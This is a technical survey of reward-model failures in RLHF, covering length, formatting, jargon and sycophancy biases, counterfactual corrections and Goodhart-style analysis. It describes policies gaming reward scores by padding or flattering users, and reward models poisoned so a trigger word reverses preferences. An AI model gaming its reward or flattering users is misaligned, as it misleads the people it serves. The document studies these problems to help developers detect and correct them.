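A reward model can put weight on a brittle feature without making any mistake as a predictor. Suppose the true value of a response is its substance s, which has variance 1. The model can't observe s directly, so it extracts a noisy reading m = s + e, where the noise e also has variance 1. It can measure length ℓ exactly. Length, scaled to variance 1, has a correlation of 0.6 with substance because writers with more to say tend to write more, but extra words alone add no value. The noise is unrelated to both substance and length.

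The best linear predictor is a·m + b·ℓ, with the weights chosen to make the average squared error as small as possible. The variance of m is 2, and its covariances with s and ℓ are 1 and 0.6, so the weights must satisfy

2a + 0.6b = 1 and 0.6a + b = 0.6.

The solution is a = 0.64/1.64, or about 0.39, and b = 0.60/1.64, or about 0.37. Length gets nearly as much weight as the reading of substance. Together they explain 61% of the variance in true value. If the developer drops length, the best weight on the reading is 0.5, and the prediction explains only 50% of the variance.

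The same weights apply to preference pairs, because taking the difference between two independent responses doubles every variance and covariance in the calculation. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to wins and losses changes the scale of the weights but keeps their ratio the same if all the quantities are normally distributed.

When a policy optimizes the score, padding a response by one standard deviation of length adds 0.37 to the score and nothing to true value. Improving the substance by one standard deviation at the same length adds 0.39 to the score and 1 to true value. The policy gets almost the same reward for either change, and padding is much easier.

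The reward model puts more weight on length when its measure of substance is noisier. If the noise has variance v, the weight on length is b = 0.6v / (v + 0.64).

| Noise variance | Weight on the reading | Weight on length | Variance explained | Without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 82% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 61% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 45% | 20% |

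If the model measured substance perfectly, the weight on length would be zero, even though length would still have a correlation of 0.6 with true value. Length gets weight only because it carries information about substance that the model's measurement misses. Measuring substance more accurately would reduce the weight on length, but more data of the same kind would not, because the model's weights are already the best ones for that data.

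*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) describes a simulation with a similar structure. A hidden variable raised both content quality and length, and the predictor's inputs were length and a noisy measurement of the content. The predictor assigned length a weight of about 0.53, although Fokoué had set length's effect on preference to zero.

The weight on length improves predictions for responses that people or models write in the ordinary way, because longer responses usually have more substance. It becomes a problem when the score is used as a target, because a policy can then add words to raise its score without adding substance. This is causal Goodhart failure, and it can start with the first padded sentence, well within the range of lengths that the judges saw.

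Statisticians and economists knew about this problem long before reward models. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) describe how ordinary regression gives weight to visible features that correlate with hidden causes, and how people who respond to the rule can change the visible feature without changing the cause. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) uses the example of a university that considers the make of car applicants arrive in. Applicants would rent fancy cars, and the make of car would soon be a much weaker predictor of success at the university.

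The low weight on the reading also has a counterpart in statistics, where noise in a measurement shrinks its weight. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) notes that the shrunken weight is best for linear prediction but understates the effect of changing the thing measured. In the example, a real improvement in substance worth 1 earns only 0.39.

The example assumes that length has no effect of its own on the quality of an answer, which is too strict for real answers. Shavit and colleagues discuss car insurers who charge less to drivers who have taken a safety course. If the course only attracts careful people, the discount rewards a proxy, but if it teaches safe driving, people who take it for the discount make the roads safer. Similarly, length is probably partly a proxy for quality and partly a cause of it.

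### Where an exploitable weight comes from

In the example, length correlated with true value in the data, and the reward model gave it the right weight for prediction. Exploitable features can also come from the judges or from the model's training.

A feature may track the labels without tracking true value because the judges make a consistent mistake. Suppose they overrate confident answers, so that each standard deviation of confident tone adds 0.3 to their opinion of a response, and that tone is unrelated to substance. The best predictor of their opinions gives tone a weight of 0.3, however well it measures substance. A model that measured substance better would therefore stop relying on length but would still reward confidence, and removing that weight would require better judgments.

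A reward model may also give a feature far more weight than the data justify, even when the feature barely tracks the labels. According to Wang, Donoway and Murfet, longer responses have only a mild advantage in the data, but reward models learn a strong link between length and score. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that reward models easily pick up features with no causal role and that noisy preference labels make the models generalize worse.

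Some of the excess weight comes from the language model that developers start with. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The preference data therefore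 can't explain why the two models score "Freedom" differently, whatever the right weight on it is.

One feature can have all three origins. For example, length may have correlated with better answers, the judges may have overrated it, and the reward model may have given it still more weight. Separating these origins requires measuring how well the feature predicts a trusted measure of true value, how well it predicts the labels, and how much the score changes when only the feature changes. An overweighted feature that is unrelated to the labels is hard to distinguish from a blind spot.

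### A study of unstable features in reward models

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the idea of Ilyas and colleagues to reward models. A model shows preference instability on a pair of responses if it ranks them correctly but some edit reverses its ranking without changing the meaning or which response a person would prefer. The study attributes this to "unstable features", which it describes as predictive but brittle.

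To look for them, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each feature j they computed the gap between the two responses,

d_j = |f_j(preferred) − f_j(rejected)|,

and called the feature unstable if the average gap changed by more than a set threshold when they altered the responses or the prompt.

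They used three kinds of alteration. In the first, a language model paraphrased the words the score was most sensitive to. The second added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. The third inserted a trigger word into the prompt of a reward model trained on data poisoned to make that word reverse its preferences. The table gives results for human-labeled pairs about harmful content. Ranges cover four reward models, except for the trigger, which applies only to the poisoned one.

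| | Paraphrase | Added verdicts | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rankings reversed | 30.7–53.2% | 26.6–76.0% | 92.5% |
| Detection accuracy, raw activity | 50.9–56.1% | 68.9–78.8% | 54.3% |
| Detection accuracy, sparse features | 92.1–94.9% | 93.9–98.2% | 92.7% |
| Rankings restored by suppressing features | 25.5–44.0% | 25.2–60.5% | 95.1% |
| Rankings restored by a learned correction | 20.5–65.3% | 81.3–100% | 21.3% |

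The detector had to distinguish reversed pairs from untouched ones, and guessing would score about 50%. The sparse features made this far easier. But the detector may rely partly on the style of the rewriting, because its accuracy on one reward model fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases.

To correct the errors, the researchers either suppressed the 200 features whose activity had risen most under the alterations or trained a small add-on that adjusted the score. The add-on preserved 85% to 98% of the rankings that had been right before any alteration. Paraphrases were the hardest to correct. On the poisoned model, suppressing the chosen features restored 35.4% of the paraphrased pairs and suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8%, so the study had not isolated the features responsible for the paraphrase errors. Suppressing the chosen features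 worked much better than suppressing random ones against added verdicts (50.4% versus 27.0%) and the trigger word (95.1% versus 14.1%).

The study assumes, without testing, that its unstable features were predictive. The absolute value in the definition discards which response won, so a feature that is higher in the rejected response half the time looks the same as one that is always higher in the chosen response. The study also found that many features rarely active on ordinary responses became strongly active on altered ones. Such features could have predicted few of the original labels, so they look more like blind spots than like the brittle patterns Ilyas and colleagues described. The trigger word did predict labels in the poisoned data, but only because an attacker had put it there.

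The edits may also have changed which answer in a pair is better. The study reports no human check of the altered pairs, and a reader might reasonably think less of a good answer that ends with a warning that it could be misleading, in which case a reversed ranking would not be an error.

One could easily test whether the unstable features were useful by computing each feature's average signed difference between the preferred and rejected responses in the unaltered pairs. An average clearly different from zero would mean that the feature had predicted the labels.

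## Whether the exploited correlations held in the preference data

This kind of check is easiest for features people can recognize. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. They measured how often some of these features accompanied the preferred response in a real training set. Then they changed each feature and compared the reward models' choices with people's.

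### Five features in one training set

The four reward models in the study ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a combination of several public datasets. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. When only one answer used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

These percentages are easier to compare with scores as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which under the Bradley-Terry model equal the score lead that would produce a win rate of p. The log-odds are 0.64 for structure and 0.18 for jargon, so a reward model with no other information should score a structured answer 0.64 points above an unstructured one. The jargon figure is uncertain. If 500 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon, sampling error alone would typically move the share by about two percentage points.

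In the second half of the study, GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two rewrites so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They used 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena users, those for sycophancy contained an invented opinion, and those for vagueness were mostly about language research. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided, though for vagueness the three were the researchers themselves.

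| Feature | Reward models chose the version with more of it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Both numbers come from the counterfactual pairs, so the −0.12 doesn't mean that these features were associated with the rejected response in the training data. Structure was associated with the chosen response there.

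Bharadwaj and colleagues computed separate correlations for the training sample and plotted them without listing the values. Structure and jargon correlated positively with the human label. The correlation in the training sample was much lower than on the counterfactual pairs for structure, higher for jargon, and about the same for length, sycophancy and vagueness.

They read the gap between −0.12 and +0.36 as a sign that reward models rely too heavily on these features. But a reward model with exactly the right weights for prediction could also show such a gap. In the earlier example of length and substance, the best predictor rewarded extra words that added nothing, so it would disagree with people who compared two answers that differed only in padding. The percentages in the table don't show excess weight either, because they count wins and ignore margins. If two responses differ only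 in one feature, even a weight of 0.01 on that feature makes the same response win every time. Showing excess weight would require the average score lead on these pairs, to compare with figures like the 0.64 for structure.

Jargon most closely resembles the brittle features that Ilyas and colleagues described in images. It was slightly correlated with preferred answers in the training data, but when the rewrite added jargon to an answer, people rejected that version about four times in five. Expert answers probably contain both jargon and expertise, and the rewrite added only the jargon. The reward models didn't favor jargon overall, but they penalized it much less than people did.

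Length and vagueness are harder to trace to the data. People chose the longer rewrite only a third of the time, and the correlation between length and preference was similar in the Skywork training data, so annotators there had presumably not favored long answers either. The reward models favored them anyway. Some of that preference may come from the language models they were trained from, as Christian and colleagues found for words like "Freedom". Some may also come from other changes in the rewrites. The paper's example of a vague answer goes through a series of labeled aspects, so it looks more structured than the specific answer beside it, and the example of a longer answer contains more technical wording.

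### Length in older and newer data

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from Llama 7B on three datasets: human comparisons from WebGPT, Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD, in which a language model was instructed to write better and worse replies. Longer responses were preferred only slightly more often in each dataset, yet the correlation between length and the reward models' scores was between 0.55 and 0.72.

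A high correlation between length and score doesn't prove that a reward model gives length too much weight. A model that can barely measure quality has few other useful features, and the WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of the labels correctly. A better test is to reduce the influence of length and see whether accuracy falls. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by the correlation between length and score.

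| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Augmented with extra pairs | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing the training pairs so that longer and shorter responses won equally often lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points and left the WebGPT model barely better than guessing. Length had therefore helped predict the labels, although some of the loss may come from having fewer pairs. Augmentation, however, cut the correlation between length and reward by a third to a half without lowering accuracy. That portion of the reliance on length was unnecessary for predicting the labels. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing, so the imbalance toward long answers in the labels can't have been its only source.

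Much of the gain in score during reinforcement learning then came from longer responses. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and Singhal and colleagues attributed only 2% of the gain to better scores among responses of similar length, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model.

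That result might mean that longer answers were better, or that the AI judges shared the bias. Picking the longest of eight ordinary answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the length-only policy's, so the judges were not choosing on length alone. Singhal and colleagues suggest that training for length under a KL penalty may have led the policy to write more descriptive answers, which would make length partly a cause of quality.

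Length bias persists after several years of work on it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five strong reward models, along with biases related to answer order and particular models' styles. Length bias doesn't always favor longer answers, though. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models gave longer mathematics solutions lower scores.

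### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants. According to the summary in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. Many later papers took this to mean that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

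Agreeing with the user is often correct, however, so a count of agreeable responses mixes flattery with accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated flattery from accuracy in three public datasets. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers Anthropic hired, Chatbot Arena from users who vote on rival answers, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

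| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

When a user's claim is valid and factual, preferring agreement tracks true value. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model could still learn from such pairs to link agreement with reward in general. A policy could then exploit that link by agreeing with users who are wrong, even though no annotator had made a mistake. In Chatbot Arena, though, the preference for agreement was strongest for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Voters were rewarding flattery in those cases, so a perfect model of their votes would reward it too. Community Alignment's annotators had a slight preference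 against agreement.

The figures depend on the AI grader, which matched the majority vote of three human labelers on 92% of 299 test items. Its errors could easily explain a gap of one or two points but are very unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points.

Much of the sycophancy in finished chatbots may come from the training stages before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage. Before preference training, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it was afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the result is weak evidence of how a reward model would score flattery. But it suggests that a reward model could inherit the tendency from the language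 model it is built from.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the sycophantic rewrite about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Developers who label preference pairs with such judges would add a correlation between sycophancy and preference that human labels lack.

### Formatting, confidence and refusals

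Audits of features chosen in advance can miss features nobody thought to check. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead found features by training a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of the two responses in each comparison. They had a language model describe each feature, then estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of winning with length held fixed. They analyzed seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers.

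In LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 percentage points. This effect agrees with the preference for structure in Skywork and can't be a side effect of length. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2025) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all have strong formatting biases.

The effect of confidence depended on the dataset. Responses lost 14 points in HH-RLHF for expressing uncertainty or deflecting, and gained 8 points on Reddit for giving a definitive, unqualified answer. In PRISM, they lost 8 points for asserting a definite opinion instead of staying neutral. If a developer pools these datasets, the resulting weight on confidence won't fit any of them.

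LMArena users also voted heavily against refusals, which lost 31 points, and often in favor of toxic content. When Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful examples, safety on the test set RewardBench 2 improved by 37%, with no loss of general performance. Because they changed only the labels, this is unusually direct evidence that an unwanted preference came from the labels.

For the other features, a correlation with the labels can't show that the feature influenced the judges. Movva and colleagues add that models can learn a feature whether or not it did. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* explains why in theory, for a simple class of policies. Standard preference training picks up irrelevant features when they are more common in preferred responses on average, or when they correlate with features that matter. As in the earlier length example, more data of the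 same kind would not prevent this.

### Sorting the features by origin

Sorting features by the three origins (true value, the judges' mistakes and the reward model's own training) takes more than the audits above, which measure only what predicts the labels. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, measured the effect on the score. They compared two small public reward models, one trained on three other datasets and one trained on the same three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets that developers meant to teach, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoilers". They then fitted

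score = prompt effect + Σ β(τ) · [1 if the text has feature τ, otherwise 0] + error,

and called β(τ) the feature's imprint. It gives the number of points that a feature adds when the other marked features stay the same. Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81.

The drop for eloquence fits the two-predictor example, in which a better measure of substance reduces the weight on length. But the HH-RLHF annotators may have cared less about eloquence than those of the earlier datasets. One could check by fitting the human choices to the same 19 features and comparing the two sets of weights. Without that comparison, "spoiler" describes only what the developers intended, and a spoiler may still predict the labels well.

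Revel and colleagues also found that the second reward model contradicted the human label on 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's marks agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with it, but on only 34% of those where both contradicted it. Some of these disagreements are probably due to bad labels, so a mismatch between score and label is weak evidence of a fault in the reward model.

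The next table puts the correlations on one scale, as log-odds that exclude pairs in which the two responses were equal on the feature. The log-odds for length use the 56% to 63% range that Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite.

| Feature | Log-odds of winning | Most likely origin of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.64 in Skywork | The judges' real preference; its link to true value is unknown |
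| Length | 0.24 to 0.53 in open datasets | Partly true value, partly excess weight |
| Agreement | 0.35 in HH-RLHF, 0.36 in Chatbot Arena, 0.10 in Community Alignment | True value for valid claims; in Chatbot Arena, labels alone for invalid moral ones |
| Jargon | 0.18 in Skywork | True value, through expertise, if the small tilt is real |
| Vagueness | No sign of a positive link in Skywork | Excess weight, or structure added by the rewrites |

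Most of these exploits start from a correlation that held in some preference data, but none of the correlations is large. A log-odds of 0.36 corresponds to winning 59% of the time. A policy that adds such a feature to every response relies on it far more than any annotator did.

We can't tell from the preference data whether structure or confidence tracks true value, because the judges who provided the labels are also the only measure of quality. A preference for lists is sound if lists help readers understand and mistaken if they merely look organized, but the preference pairs would be identical either way. Lamparth and colleagues point out more generally that preference data alone can't fully identify which features cause quality. Identifying them requires experiments or an independent check, such as testing what readers learned from each answer.

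### Counterfactual augmentation

If a feature gets its weight from a correlation in the data, adding pairs that break the correlation should reduce the weight. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, keeping the preference label unchanged. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases added examples from Chatbot Arena, and trained the reward models further on this data.

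On average, reward models' disagreement with people on the counterfactual pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often reward models and people chose the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The changes differed widely between features. The table gives them in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | How often reward models chose it | Disagreement with people |
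|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. It may have worsened for structure and sycophancy, which the reward models had not overvalued compared with people. In every new pair, the response with the feature is the rejected one, so the method lowers the feature's weight even when that weight was already right. The method suits features that people dislike in isolation, and developers would need human judgments on counterfactual pairs to identify them.

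Augmentation hardly changed scores on RewardBench, a standard test set of preference pairs. A model corrected for length, jargon and vagueness together lost about 0.9%, whereas Singhal and colleagues lost 7 to 9 points of accuracy by balancing length. Perhaps augmentation mostly removed excess weight on these features. Or the features may predict preferences less well in RewardBench than in ordinary comparisons, so that relying on them less hardly lowers the score.

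Test sets also have surface patterns. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding such shortcuts, examined RewardBench 2. In one of its six parts, length and formatting mostly mark the rejected response, so a reward model biased toward long answers would score lower there and recover once the bias was corrected. In another, apologetic refusals have an odds ratio of 161. To measure how much accuracy a correction loses, one would have to test it on new human comparisons of ordinary responses, and Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that RewardBench is a coarse measure.

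*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, applies the same idea to a single feature. It generates counterfactual pairs meant to separate the quality of the content from its length.

### Splitting the representation

Augmentation requires someone to name the feature first. CausalRM, which Yang and colleagues propose in their paper on factored causal representations, is designed to avoid this requirement. It divides the network's internal summary of a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the score from the causal part alone. A second predictor is trained to predict the human preference from the non-causal part, while the rest of the network is trained to make that prediction fail. A third component is trained to reconstruct the original summary from both parts, which prevents the network from discarding information.

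Here robustness came with higher average accuracy. "Familiar" means test pairs from the same source as the training data.

| Test pairs | Standard reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, familiar | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, other sources | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, familiar | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, other sources | 59.7% | 62.3% |

There were losses on individual tests, the largest a drop from 60.2% to 58.4% on the MATH problems.

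In another experiment, Yang and colleagues planted a brittle feature by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the prefix, it was the preferred one 16 times out of 17. At test time, they added the prefix to preferred and rejected responses equally often. On familiar dialogue, the standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than without any planted prefixes, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

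It isn't obvious why this works. The training objective pushes whatever predicts the label into the causal part and out of the non-causal part. The prefix predicted the label extremely well, and nothing in the objective distinguishes a planted phrase from a good argument. CausalRM also limits how much information the causal part can hold, which may favor signals that recur across many kinds of pairs. But InfoRM, a related method with such a limit and no split, lost 4.0 points on the same test. The result is good evidence of robustness to one artificial prefix, but much weaker evidence that the network has found the causes of human preference.

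Accuracy is an incomplete measure of the harm a correction can do. On familiar mathematics pairs, InfoRM was only 1.8 points less accurate than the standard reward model. But when Yang and colleagues trained a policy with each reward model, the InfoRM policy answered 48.0% of the problems correctly, compared with 67.8% for the standard model's policy and 74.0% for CausalRM's.

Lamparth and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy of the same kind when they retested a published length correction on five reward models. On one set of prompts, the correction cut the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools responses to different prompts, while a policy chooses among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now gave longer responses lower scores, and for three of them the correlation between length and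 score was stronger in absolute terms than before the correction. On grade-school mathematics, the accuracy of answers picked by best-of-n with one of the corrected models fell by 3.6 percentage points.

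## Regressional failure: a real correlation that pays less than the score promises

Correlations in preference data describe existing responses. To predict how good an optimized policy's responses will be, we also need to know which responses the optimization makes more common.

### What optimization changes

For best-of-n, this is easy to work out. Take one prompt, and let u be the share of the base policy's responses that score below a given response. That response wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n draws could be the one that produces it. Ignoring ties,

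best-of-n probability = base probability × n·u^(n−1).

The exact solution to KL-penalized training also reweights the base policy, by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), as Hsu, Lei and Chen note in *Best-of-Tails* (2026). As in best-of-n sampling, the factor depends on the response only through its score. In best-of-n with n = 64, a response that outscores 99% of the others becomes 34 times as likely, whether it scored well because it is good or because it is long.

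Two responses with the same score therefore keep the same odds relative to each other. If 30% of the base policy's responses with a score of 2 are good, then 30% of the optimized policy's responses with that score are good too. The optimized policy produces more high-scoring responses, and how good they are depends on a single curve, the average true value of the base policy's responses at each score.

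Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build on a formula from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that expresses the result of best-of-n in terms of this curve:

average true value = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du,

where Q(u) is the average true value of responses at rank u. They proved that the result of best-of-n can't change direction more often than Q does. If higher-ranked responses are always at least as good on average, extra draws never hurt. If Q rises and then falls, true value can do the same as n grows. At n = 64, about half of the winning responses come from the top 1% by score, so a reward model can do well on an ordinary accuracy test and still fail where best-of-n uses it.

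### A curve that rises too slowly

In regressional failure, the curve keeps rising, but each extra point of score brings less than a point of true value. Gao and colleagues model the score as X + Z, where X is the true value and Z is an independent error. If both are normally distributed, then

E[X | score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the slope of the curve. A response with an unusually high score probably has both high true value and a lucky error. On average, each contributes to the extra score in proportion to its variance, so if the variances are equal, half of the extra score comes from true value. The formula also holds approximately when the error isn't normal but stays within a narrow range.

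Suppose true value has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and its correlation with the score is 0.6. The error variance is then about 1.78, and the slope is 0.36. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. (*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives √(2 log n) as an upper limit, which is 3.72 here.) Someone who could see true value directly would pick a response worth 3.24. The score has a standard deviation of 1.67, so the highest-scoring response has a score of 5.40 and a true value of 0.36 × 5.40, or 1.94.

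| Draws | Value when selecting on true value | Winning score | Value when selecting on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.56 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.18 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.40 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 6.42 | 2.31 |

In this model, more draws always help, but each one helps less than the last. Gao and colleagues measured gold scores that eventually fell, which this model can't produce.

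The model does fit the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. With normally distributed scores, the exact KL-penalized solution raises both the score and the true value in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, but the true value rises more slowly. Gao and colleagues found that their proxy scores also grew roughly in proportion to this square root. They interpret the difference between that slope and the slope of the linear part of the gold-score curve as the amount of regressional failure. Under some simplifying assumptions, they calculate that collecting fresh comparisons during training would not change this amount.

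### What calibration fixes

In the example with 1,000 draws, the winning response has a score of 5.40 but a true value of 1.94, so the score overstates its value by 3.46. Selecting by a perfect score would have given a true value of 3.24, which is 1.30 higher.

Calibration removes the disappointment. Multiplying every score by 0.36 makes each one an accurate prediction of average true value and lowers the winner's score to 1.94. But the ranking doesn't change, so the same response wins and the loss of 1.30 remains. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models' scores in a similar way and noted that this did not affect best-of-n. In KL-penalized training, multiplying the scores by 0.36 has the same effect as making β about 2.8 times as large, so the policy stays closer to the base policy, but the reward model is no better at recognizing good responses.

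Garrabrant's original blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, gives similar advice. If regressional failure is the only problem, the best choice is still the option with the highest score. A second proxy with independent errors can then be used to accurately estimate that option's value. Reducing the lost value requires a proxy that correlates better with the goal.

A calibrated score still contains errors, but they are no longer independent of true value. It underrates the best responses and overrates the worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the normal model to errors with a covariance C with true value. The slope becomes

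(Var(X) + C) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2C).

For the calibrated score in the example, the error variance is 0.64 and the covariance is −0.64, so the slope is 0.36 / 0.36 = 1. True value now rises by one point, on average, for each one-point increase in score.

The same is true of a reward model that uses brittle features, if it weights them correctly. If the score is the average true value of responses with the features the model detects, then responses with a score of 2 are worth 2 on average, whether the model relied on length, formatting or the quality of the argument. In the earlier example of a reward model that combined length with a noisy measure of substance, best-of-1000 would gain 2.53 in true value, exactly as much as the score predicts. Without length, it would gain only 2.29, so a developer who removed length because it is brittle would make best-of-n worse.

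This holds only for responses like those in the training data, and only if the labels reflect true value and not the judges' mistakes.

### Long answers and padded answers

In the same example, the responses that win best-of-1000 are much better than usual and, on average, 2.49 standard deviations longer. Padding an average response to that length would raise its score by 0.91 without changing its true value.

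Causal Goodhart failure requires an intervention, which here is the padding. Best-of-n can pick a padded response only if the base policy happened to generate one.

Gao and colleagues describe causal failure as a generalization of regressional failure and expected the two to look alike in their experiments. The reweighting argument explains why, since the average true value at each score already includes responses that the base policy padded. If padded responses are fairly common at every score, they make the curve less steep, as independent noise would.

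The resemblance ends when optimization reaches text that the base policy almost never writes. Suppose one base response in 10,000 is heavily padded, with a score of 5 and a true value of 0. The other responses have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each point of their score is worth a point of true value. The exact KL-penalized solution then gives these results.

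| Penalty β | Share of padded responses | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 1/2 | 23% | 2.69 | 1.54 |
| 1/3 | 78% | 4.57 | 0.65 |

Padding hardly matters under the strongest penalty, and the score is nearly accurate. With the weakest penalty, most responses are padded, and true value is less than half its level at β = 1/2. A test on a few thousand ordinary responses would probably not reveal the problem, because the sample might include no padded ones.

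In practice, reinforcement learning can also depart from the exact solution. It changes parameters that affect many responses at once, so a policy may learn to pad every answer. At a given score, its responses would then contain more filler than the base policy's, and the original curve would no longer predict their true value.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) may describe an example of causal failure. Researchers trained a legal reasoning model on a score that rewarded surface features of its answers. Every feature moved strongly in the rewarded direction, and the model's responses eventually reached the length limit. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. This is causal failure only if the features tracked quality before training, since otherwise the proxy was bad from the start.

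### When a few errors are very large

The slope formula assumes that large errors are extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. The assumption fails for a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which the chance that an error exceeds a given level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises.

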